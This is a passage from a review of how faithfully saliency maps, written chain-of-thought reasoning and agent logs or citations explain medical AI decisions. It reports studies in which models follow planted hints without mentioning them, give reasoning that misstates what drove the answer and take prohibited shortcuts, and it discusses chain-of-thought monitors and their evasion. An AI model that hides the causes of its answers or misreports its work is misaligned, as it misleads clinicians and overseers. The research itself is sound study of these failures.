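Guided Grad-CAM was the version that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to show that maps help people judge a network. They asked 54 online workers to compare two networks that gave the same correct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated the more accurate network 1.27 points more reliable with Guided Grad-CAM images and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation images. Both sets of images helped people pick the better network, although neither method passed the later checks.

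*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and passed. So a failure may be due to the test as much as to the method. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can change with the model and still mark the wrong place.

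### Tests on medical images

Early medical tests mostly measured whether the heat map covered the disease. Arun and colleagues (2021) tested common methods on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, and most did no better than a baseline that marked the same average location on every image. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps with outlines drawn by radiologists and found that the maps located abnormalities less well than radiologists did. But if a model relies on something other than the disease, a faithful map should miss the disease. In several 2026 studies, researchers therefore also altered the image and measured the effect on the model's output.

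In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign lesions on mammograms and tested Grad-CAM and two other methods on 1,345 views that contained cancer. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of non-dense breasts and 44% of views of dense breasts. At least part of this gap arose because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located less well.

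Jaheen then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours and, separately, did the same with the lowest-scoring pixels. In 94% to 99% of views, replacing the high-scoring pixels lowered the cancer score more. The maps therefore nearly always carried some information about what the classifier used, even when they missed the cancer. This test is easy to pass, since a map only has to do better than its own reverse. The classifiers also relied less on the cancer itself in dense breasts, so some of the maps that missed it may have accurately shown what a poor classifier used.

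The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heat maps of breast MRI scans by removing the highest-scoring patches first and measuring how quickly the model lost confidence. A lower number means a faster loss and a better map. Painting the patches black gave 0.355 for random removal and 0.346 for the best method, which is hardly a difference. Blocking the patches from the model's internal computation instead gave 0.512 for random removal and 0.336 for the two best methods, one of them Grad-CAM. A variant called HiResCAM was slightly worse than random in the first test and clearly better in the second. Black patches resemble nothing in a normal scan, so the model may lose confidence whichever patches they replace.

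The results are worse for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid small squares of a chest X-ray one at a time and recorded how much the answer shifted. They compared these shifts with the model's attention map, which shows how heavily the model weighted each square. For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, and for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to −0.17, so the maps had a slight tendency to highlight squares that mattered less. On a second set of X-rays, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The maps probably contain almost no information about which squares affected the answer.

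A fifth model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was very little for a map to explain. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the location tests on the same images, so a map that works can pass those tests.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, assembled 3,940 cases with good evidence of what the model used. For each question that a model answered correctly, they edited the finding out of the region that experts had marked. They kept the case only if this edit flipped the answer and editing the rest of the image instead did not. None of 11 existing attribution methods found the region reliably. On one of the three datasets, when the models answered directly, the overlap between the best existing method's box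 and the true region was only 14% of the area the two covered together. Another method always covered the whole region, but only because it marked much more of the image, and just 8% of the marked area was correct.

Xiong and colleagues also propose their own method, which blanks out one named part of the anatomy at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer drops. It beat the others on all three datasets, although its overlap on the hardest was only 15%.

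On this evidence, a Grad-CAM map from an ordinary image classifier usually reflects something the classifier used, though the extent varies with the model and the test. Nobody has shown this for the attention maps of general vision-language models.

### When the map covers the right region

Even a heat map that covers the disease may not show what the prediction rested on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier to keep its heat maps consistent when scans were flipped or cropped. The highest point of the map then landed on the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%. If the maps had also become more faithful to what the classifier used, scores should have improved on three tests that removed or restored parts of the image. One score improved, one got worse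 and one did not change. The classifier also recognised about 94% of pituitary tumours, although the highest point of the map fell on the tumour in fewer than 13% of those images. Earlier researchers had found that the parts of these scans outside the tumour can reveal its type.

A heat map also does not show what the model recognised in a region, as Cinà and colleagues noted about the kidney. A map for collapsed lung might correctly cover the upper left chest, where a doctor has already inserted a drain to let the air out. If the model detected the drain and not the collapse, it will miss untreated patients. An engineer could test this by editing the drain out of the image and running the model again.

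Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network gave a probability of over 99.99% that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM's heat map for "dog" still marked the dog, although the network now gave "dog" a probability of practically zero. They present this as a sign of robustness, and in a way it is. But it also means that a heat map for "cancer" over a lump does not show that the model gave cancer a high probability.

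### Finding shortcuts across many cases

Developers have had more success with these methods, mainly in finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier.

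Ribeiro and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted online messages as Christian or atheist was right 94% of the time on held-out messages. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Its accuracy fell to 57% on ordinary websites about religion, where a version trained without many of these words reached 69%.

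Selvaraju and colleagues found something similar in a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. Its heat maps kept marking faces and hair. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined one component of a network that reads chest X-rays. In 123 of 200 images, this component concentrated on text in the corner and largely ignored the lungs. The text may have affected the network's diagnoses, but this finding doesn't prove it, because attention can be a poor guide to what changes an answer. Researchers could test this by covering the text and checking whether the diagnoses change.

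A heat-map method that is sometimes wrong can still help a developer find a flaw in a classifier, but it can mislead a doctor who sees only one map. Suppose a classifier relies on a printed label in the corner of the X-ray, and the method marks the true basis of the prediction 70% of the time and a random place otherwise. A developer who looks at 200 maps will see the label marked in about 140 of them, enough to notice the pattern. She can then cover the label, see whether the outputs change, and retrain the model. If the doctor's one map is among the other 60 and marks the lung, it will reassure her about a tool that ignored the lung. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that such maps more often improve clinicians' impressions than their decisions.

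The developer's advantage also depends on the method making different mistakes on different images. If it marks the lungs regardless of what the model relied on, looking at 200 maps will mislead her as much as looking at one.

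## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

A language model's written reasoning can support its answer without showing how the model reached it. The reasoning looks like a record of that process because, unlike a heat map, it comes from the model itself, usually before the answer. Suppose a doctor asks a model why an elderly patient is short of breath. The model writes that he has swollen ankles, crackles in both lungs and an enlarged heart on his X-ray, and concludes that he has heart failure. The doctor can check all three findings, and they support the diagnosis. But the patient's record also contains the words "known heart failure", which the model doesn't mention. A doctor wrote them by mistake, and colleagues have copied them from note to note since. If those words determined the answer, the model would probably have diagnosed heart failure even if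 the findings had been much weaker.

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reports its internal computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought by how much they relied on this assumption. Of the 35 papers on medicine, 14 based their methods or safety claims on it.

### Why the text may or may not matter

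A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and it computes each one from all the text before it, including its own earlier sentences, so an early sentence can affect the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. If the model takes the 13 from its own text, that line is part of the calculation, and writing 16 there would have led to 33.

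However, the model also receives the question as input for every word it writes, so information can pass from the question to the answer without going through the reasoning. If the training data included many similar questions, the answer may be determined before the reasoning begins. A detail the reasoning omits, such as the copied "known heart failure", may also influence the answer.

A model may also do several calculations at once and describe only one of them. Barez and colleagues recount a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

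We therefore need to find out both whether the text influenced the answer and whether it correctly reports what did. A text can influence the answer and still be unfaithful. In the heart failure case, the mistaken note might have led the model to write about swollen ankles, and that sentence might then have led it to the diagnosis. A doctor who read the text would see a real step in the process but would not know that the note had started it.

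### Three kinds of test

As with other explanations, reading the text cannot settle either question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate answers that three commercial models gave to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians scored logical consistency, accuracy and potential harm, among other things, and the paper presents these scores as a measure of faithfulness. But the physicians saw only the questions and answers, so they could not tell how a model had reached its answer.

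Researchers instead change something and see what happens. They have three main ways of doing this:

1. They alter the reasoning. For example, they delete a sentence or cut the text short, and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, the model may not have depended on the text. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).
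2. They alter the question. They remove a fact that the reasoning cited, or change a clinical detail, and ask again.
3. They plant a hint that favours one answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023).

### Planted hints

The hint test is the most convincing of these because the researcher knows one cause of the answer. If adding a hint is the only change and the model switches to the hinted option, the hint caused the switch, and an explanation that does not mention the hint leaves out a cause.

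Turpin and colleagues hinted at an answer by putting several example questions before the real one, all with the correct option in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

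Later researchers repeated the test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, reports that when the prompt contained an explicit answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason seems to make it more likely to mention hints, although the two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the rate depends on the test.

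Afolabi and colleagues applied the test to medicine, using 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each question with an added line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B was wrong. ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint appeared in 51% of Claude's explanations and in almost none of the other two models' explanations.

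Some of these results are less alarming than they sound. A model whose user says "the correct answer is B" may treat that as an instruction, as a student might if an examiner said it. The researchers also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, and their automatic search for phrases such as "the hint suggests" could have missed subtler acknowledgements. When they repeated Turpin's test of answer position, the position had almost no effect, and the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of the cases where it was wrong. That weakness of the 2023 models seems to have disappeared, at least on these questions.

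A reasoning model first writes a long working text, called the trace, and then a response for the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the two in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They took 8,627 medical questions and added one false sentence to each. In one version, the sentence was a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and in the other, it only stated that the wrong option was correct.

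The models tested were R1-14B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4. The bare assertion misled all three more than the made-up claim did. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after a made-up claim. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, but one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

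Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked 1,153 of the questions to see how often the text mentioned the false sentence. The traces of R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 81% to 98% of cases. (OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's traces.) The responses mentioned it much less often:

| Model | Responses that mentioned the bare assertion | Responses that mentioned the made-up claim |
|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 27% | 90% |
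| gpt-oss-120b | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 48% |

In most cases where the two open models left the made-up claim out of the response, the claim appeared in the trace. However, the researchers counted any sentence that repeated the claim as a mention, even if the text did not say that the claim affected the answer.

An omission isn't always a fault either. When a response did not mention the made-up claim, the model had chosen the wrong option only 2% to 15% of the time, so there was usually no influence to report. But the model had followed the bare assertion in 61% to 88% of the responses that did not mention it. So if a response leaves out a doubtful line in the record, a doctor cannot conclude that the line had no effect, especially if it just states a diagnosis, as "known heart failure" does.

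Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a short explanation has to leave something out and the hint may be only one of several causes of the answer. But the hint is the cause the doctor most needs to know about, because she could check it and find it wrong.

### Removing what the model cited

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether models used the facts they cited. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. Then they blacked out one quotation in the question and asked again. They call this removing a reasoning step, although they edited the question, not the reasoning. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

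*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to evaluate these models, calls this the closest thing so far to a clinical test of faithfulness and considers the result consistent with the model making up its reasons afterward. But the example that Afolabi and colleagues print shows that an unchanged answer proves little. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells with large bubbles full of microbes. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, and the silver hair and abnormal cells remained. A doctor who had relied on all these facts would still give the same diagnosis, because the remaining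 ones are enough.

Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter, since it misses steps that work together. In ChatGPT's case, removing a step spoiled more answers than it corrected. ChatGPT had originally answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, and on average a removal spoiled 5% of those answers, or about 4.6. It corrected 31% of the 8 wrong answers, or about 2.5, so accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, which would be odd if the models had used the cited facts. They reach this result by comparing percentages, such as the 31% and the 5%, that come from groups of very different sizes.

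Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted mentions of each concept in turn from the question. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. It changed less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). It also changed less often when the model gave the same answer each time the question was repeated. The researchers call the difference between correct and wrong answers a paradox, and conclude that correct and consistent answers often rest on shortcuts.

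A simpler explanation is that an easy question usually contains several clues to the answer, so losing one makes little difference, while a model that is unsure of its answer may change it no matter what the researchers delete. On repeated runs of the same question, the model OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer only about 73% of the time. If the deletion runs allowed the same random variation, many of its answers would have changed even with nothing deleted. Bolla and colleagues could have measured this by deleting words that the model had not cited, but they did not. They also list DiGeorge syndrome among the concepts deleted in their printed example, but the case as printed never mentions it, so it is unclear what they removed.

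Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement between models as confirmation. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. The lists are too unstable to show whether two models agreed for the same reasons, because even when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%.

### Changing a clinical detail

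Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the largest medical test, described in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, on 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They changed details that a careful reader should notice by altering the patient's age or sex, replacing "reports fever" with "does not report fever", or swapping words such as "mild" and "severe".

In their main example, the researchers ask Llama-3.1-8B which of four drugs prevents acute mountain sickness: acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin or diltiazem. The model identifies the condition as acute mountain sickness and correctly chooses acetazolamide. The researchers then change "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, which develops in people who live at high altitude for years. But the model writes that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", discusses the treatment of the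 acute illness instead of the chronic one, and chooses acetazolamide again.

Xu and colleagues sorted 10,615 such cases by whether the reasoning mentioned the edit and whether the answer changed:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The researchers searched the text for the new word, which could miss reasoning that accounted for the change in other words. When they had another language model judge the text by its meaning, the figure rose from 72.9% to 74.3%. They consider this figure the main sign that the written reasoning is disconnected from the question.

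Keeping the same answer after the edit was usually appropriate. Acetazolamide, for example, is probably still the best of the four options for chronic mountain sickness. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the correct answer had clearly changed. That figure includes questions they found ambiguous, which made up 38% for the stricter clinician. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the answers usually didn't need to change, which is why they also examined the reasoning.

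But a faithful account does not have to mention a detail that made no difference to the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses a broken wrist from an X-ray report, and the diagnosis stays the same when the researchers change the patient from a man to a woman. If the reasoning does not mention the patient's sex, the case would count toward the 72.9%, although the reasoning left out nothing that affected the diagnosis. The mountain sickness case is worse because the reasoning misstates the question, but both cases count toward the 72.9% in the same way.

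The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because in those cases the answer changed after the edit but the reasoning did not mention it. The researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The figure was 35.8% for one small reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1. The clinicians reviewed 75 answers that had changed after an edit and agreed that 10 of the changes were harmful.

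These percentages come from only 11 of the 14 models. For the other three (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), the researchers kept the answers to the edited questions but not the reasoning. The 11 models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and some were poor at the task. Meditron-7B answered only 24% of the questions correctly. The result may not hold for the much larger models that doctors are likely to use.

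### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues had done. They cut it short, deleted or swapped steps, changed numbers, or inserted an irrelevant sentence, and then let the model continue. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. In a further test on nine of the models, asking for step-by-step reasoning did not usually make them more accurate than asking for the answer directly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They note that decorative reasoning may still accurately describe what drove the answer, and that it may help a reader check the answer.

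However, accuracy can stay the same while many answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of the answers of one model, Mistral-7B. Much of this was probably just instability, since replacing a few words with synonyms changed 23%. But for Qwen2.5-14B, cutting the reasoning short changed 17% of the answers and using synonyms changed almost none, so the content of the reasoning must have influenced at least some of its answers.

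The test can also miss steps that the model used. Barez and colleagues report that when Lanham and colleagues deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, the model still answered 12. It may have used the line when it was there and reached the answer another way when it was not. Edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may show only that the text was strange, which is the same problem the black patches caused in the breast scans.

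To get around this, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had chosen the false option without mentioning the false sentence. They copied the beginning of each trace, unedited, under the same question with the false sentence removed, and let the model finish 30 times from each starting point. Because the false sentence was gone, any remaining tendency to choose the false option had to come from the copied text.

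When the false sentence was a made-up clinical claim, the first 35% of a typical trace was enough to make the model choose the false option half the time. When it was a bare assertion, this took 72% of the trace. In these cases the written reasoning led the model to the wrong answer but did not show where the error came from. The evidence is limited to 40 traces from one small model. The researchers did not run the same test on traces from ordinary questions, so the later effect of the bare assertion might just reflect how late the model usually commits to an answer.

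### When a task is too hard to do without writing

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. The models that Xu and colleagues tested usually did just as well on these exams without writing any reasoning, so there is little reason to expect the text to matter much there. But Scott Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results, the text is part of the computation, and it becomes hard for the model to hide what it is doing.

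In a simple dose calculation, a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kg, and the syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. The model writes 18 × 15 = 270 mg, then 270 ÷ 120 × 5 = 11.25 ml. If the model cannot do the whole calculation in one step, the 11.25 depends on the written 270, and a nurse who checks the 270 is checking a step the model used. A large model can probably do this sum in one step, but not a long enough calculation. Bolla and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty matters, because deleting a cited concept changed more answers on hard questions. But only 23 of their questions were hard, and an unsure model would show the same pattern.

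Barez and colleagues accept that the text may be part of the computation in some tasks, but they want researchers to test this for each task instead of assuming it. They point out that some models solve more problems when they can write meaningless dots before answering, so part of the benefit of writing may come from the extra computation and not from what the words say. They also argue that a model computes many things in parallel, while a text can describe only one line of thought. Even in the dose calculation, the model might write every step of the arithmetic and still not reveal why it used 15 mg per kg and not 10.

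I think the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

A text can leave out important causes and still contain enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this by using a second language model to check the texts for answers that the false sentence had corrupted. Given an open model's trace and a description of what to look for, the second model caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. From the responses alone, it never caught more than 32%.

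Even at the better figure, the monitor would be hard to use on a ward. If 50 of 1,000 answers were corrupted, it would catch 39 of them and raise about 48 false alarms, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

Nobody has yet shown for which clinical tasks a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. Researchers have made such comparisons only outside medicine.

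### What the doctor gets to see

The reasoning trace is the most informative text in these studies, but doctors often cannot read it. Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the providers of the leading commercial models withhold the full trace. Users may get a summary or only the response, and a summary can leave out a cause that the trace mentions.

A doctor who sees only the response can still check its claims against the patient. To find out whether the copied note mattered in the heart failure case, she can delete "known heart failure" from a copy of the record and ask again, as in the sepsis example, preferably several times because answers can vary by chance. If the model now usually suggests pneumonia, the note probably led to the first diagnosis, regardless of the written reasoning. If it still suggests heart failure, the note may have influenced the first answer, but the model can reach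 that diagnosis without it.

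## What can be checked when a system cites sources, uses tools and acts?

A clinician can compare an agent's own account of what it did with its execution trace, or log, but she has no such record when a language model answers from memory. An ordinary prescribing decision shows which questions about a recommendation the log leaves open.

### One drug and two creatinine results

Apixaban prevents blood clots. Doctors often prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, and the usual dose is 5 mg twice a day. The US label halves this dose for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.)

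Suppose an agent recommends the reduced dose for a woman with atrial fibrillation. It writes that she is 82 and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, so she meets two of the three criteria. The execution trace contains four steps:

| Step | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up age and weight | 82 years, 64 kg |
| 2 | Search the record for creatinine | 1.6 mg/dL, five months ago |
| 3 | Open the dosing section of the label | The three criteria |
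| 4 | Draft an order | Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day |

The creatinine result is five months old. The laboratory measured her creatinine again this week and got 1.2, so she meets only the age criterion and should have the full dose. Half the dose would give her less protection against a stroke.

The agent's explanation would read the same if the 1.6 had come back this morning. It states the label's rule correctly and applies it correctly to that number. The doctor can find the mistake only by checking the result's date in the trace or the chart.

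She might ask four different questions about this recommendation:

- **What did the agent do?** The trace shows that it made two searches, opened the label and drafted an order.
- **What did it find?** The trace also shows this, including the date of the creatinine result.
- **Do the findings support the conclusion?** The trace doesn't say. The doctor has to compare the findings with the label and decide whether a five-month-old result will do.
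- **Why did it take these steps and not others?** Nothing in the trace explains why the agent accepted the old result without looking for a newer one.

### Why the log can be reliable when the choice of steps is opaque

A language model needs a separate program to search a patient's chart. The model writes a request, and the program runs the search, returns the result and can log both the request and the result. As long as the model can't edit the log, a reviewer can use it to check whether the model looked up the latest creatinine, even if the model's summary is wrong about this.

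*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents audit patient records. It gave credit for a step described in an agent's report only when the log confirmed that the step had happened. Where the report and the log differed, it graded what the agent had actually done.

A log is complete only if it covers every route by which the agent can act. In the same test, some agents reached the records through a command line or their own code, so the count of tool calls did not include those requests. Even a complete log can contain an accurate copy of a wrong laboratory value. It also shows that a result reached the agent, but not whether the agent used it.

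The model's choice of steps is as opaque as its other output, because it produces a search request the same way it produces an answer. If the doctor asks why it didn't look for a newer creatinine result, the reply is more generated text and may be as unfaithful as the model's other written reasoning. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* acknowledges that why, when and how an agent calls a tool remains a black box, even when the user can see everything the tool returned.

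An engineer can still find some faults by experiment. She could give the agent both creatinine results with the old one listed first, then run the case again with the order reversed. If the agent uses whichever result comes first, she can fix that without knowing what happened inside the model, for example by having the search tool return the newest result first.

### Whether a citation exists, supports the claim and shaped the answer

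Software can check whether a cited source exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it. It is hardest to find out whether the source influenced the answer, since a model can produce an answer first and then search for a source to cite.

Wu and colleagues (2025) built a program called SourceCheckup to test whether sources support the claims attached to them. They applied it to seven language models' answers to 800 medical questions and found that between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Searching the web helped, but about 30% of the individual statements by GPT-4o with web search still had no support in the cited source.

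Chatrath and colleagues found a similar gap in 16 newer systems, each a language model together with the software that runs it as an agent. The systems had to work from a fixed library of guidelines and hospital policies. Between 95% and 100% of the citations pointed to a real document and a real range of lines, but the cited passage supported the claim only 47% to 81% of the time, depending on the system. These last figures may be somewhat too low, because support was judged by a language model that sometimes gave no credit for passages the agent had quoted almost word for word.

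The systems were much more accurate when they cited the patient's own record, which supported 87% to 97% of their clinical claims. This may be because a claim such as "creatinine 1.2 on Tuesday" either matches the record or doesn't, while a guideline may have exceptions several lines away from the cited passage.

A working link therefore gives a doctor very weak evidence that a recommendation is right. In the apixaban case, the link to the label works and the label supports the rule, but the recommendation is still wrong. The doctor has to check both the rule and the patient's data.

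To test whether the library shaped the answers, the researchers ran five systems on 148 cases with and without the documents. Accuracy rose slightly for two systems, fell for two and stayed the same for one, and chance could explain all of the changes. This suggests that the systems could often reach the same verdicts without the documents they cited, perhaps because they had learned the published guidelines in training. But as with the tests that edited a model's reasoning, similar accuracy doesn't prove that the documents had no influence.

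A more direct test is to change the source. Suppose the agent has the correct creatinine of 1.2, and an engineer edits its copy of the label to raise the weight limit from 60 kg to 65 kg. The patient weighs 64 kg, so under the edited label she meets two criteria and should get the reduced dose. The agent will recommend 2.5 mg if it works from the edited page, but if it relies on the real rule it learned in training, it will probably recommend 5 mg and may still cite the page.

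The difference matters most when a hospital's policy departs from the published guideline, or when the guideline has changed since the model's training. An agent that answers from memory will then give outdated advice while linking to the current document.

The sequence of events in the log can sometimes show that the agent opened a cited source too late to use it. If the agent drafted the order before it opened the label, the label can't have shaped the draft. But opening the label first doesn't prove that the agent used it, because the agent may still have answered from memory.

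*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* describes a case in which a search seems to have changed the model's answer. A woman with poorly controlled asthma has a very fast heartbeat. The model first proposes adenosine, the standard treatment, then flags that it may be unsafe in asthma, searches for guidance and changes its recommendation to verapamil. Without its tools, the same model recommended adenosine. A physician can open the cited guideline and check the warning. However, the model had flagged the asthma risk before it searched, so it might have switched drugs even if the search had found nothing. Rerunning the case with the search results hidden would help settle this.

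### Marking the investigation as well as the answer

An agent can also reach the right answer through a flawed process. Chatrath and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They worked with clinicians to write 25 types of question that hospital auditors might ask about a past admission, and applied each to 30 real patients, for a total of 750 cases. The agents could answer yes or no, or say that the record lacked the necessary data or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

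One question is whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan. The answer is yes if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL above its baseline or to at least 1.5 times the baseline. The baseline is the lowest result from 3 to 12 months before admission, or the result on admission if there is no earlier one. If a patient had a creatinine of 0.9 eight months before admission, 1.2 on admission and 1.3 after the scan, the rise from baseline is 0.4 and the answer is yes. An agent that used the admission result as the baseline would find a rise of only 0.1 and answer no.

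Using the old result is correct in this audit, though it was the mistake in the apixaban case. A program that flagged every old result would raise a false alarm here, so someone has to specify which result each question requires.

For each type of question, clinicians also listed steps an agent must take and shortcuts it must avoid. For instance, it must not treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time the procedure took place. A language model then graded each agent's report and log against the list.

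The 16 systems gave the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. When the researchers counted only right verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, the scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. The drops varied enough to change the systems' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 76.1% to 71.3%.

The systems whose clinical claims best matched the cited records were no more accurate in their verdicts overall and, if anything, slightly less so. An agent can cite its facts correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because it applies the wrong rule or leaves out the fact that matters.

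All the systems also gave definite answers too often. When the record couldn't settle the question, they still answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases. They wrongly declined to answer in only 7% to 17% of cases where the record did settle the question.

In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is a possible cause, but nobody had taken a sample, so infection could not be confirmed or excluded from the record. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a definite verdict, and seven of those verdicts were that infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the 13, even though it identified that the patient should have had the test. The three systems that correctly reported the data as missing would have been rated highest by an auditor who looked only at the verdicts, but they took none of the five required steps, and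 one of them gave a confidence of 0%.

Running an agent again does not reliably reveal its errors. When the researchers ran five systems three times on the same 148 cases, each gave the same wrong verdict all three times in 14% to 21% of cases. A doctor who repeated the apixaban request might get the same outdated creatinine result every time.

These results depend heavily on language models as markers. Three models voted on the reference verdicts, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of the 24 decided by two votes to one. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters and also marked much of the agents' work, and it came first in the test with the smallest loss for shortcuts. A panel of five models gave the investigations similar overall scores, so favouritism by GPT-5.5 probably doesn't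 explain the small loss. But its accuracy could partly reflect agreement with its own vote.

### When the log is too long to read

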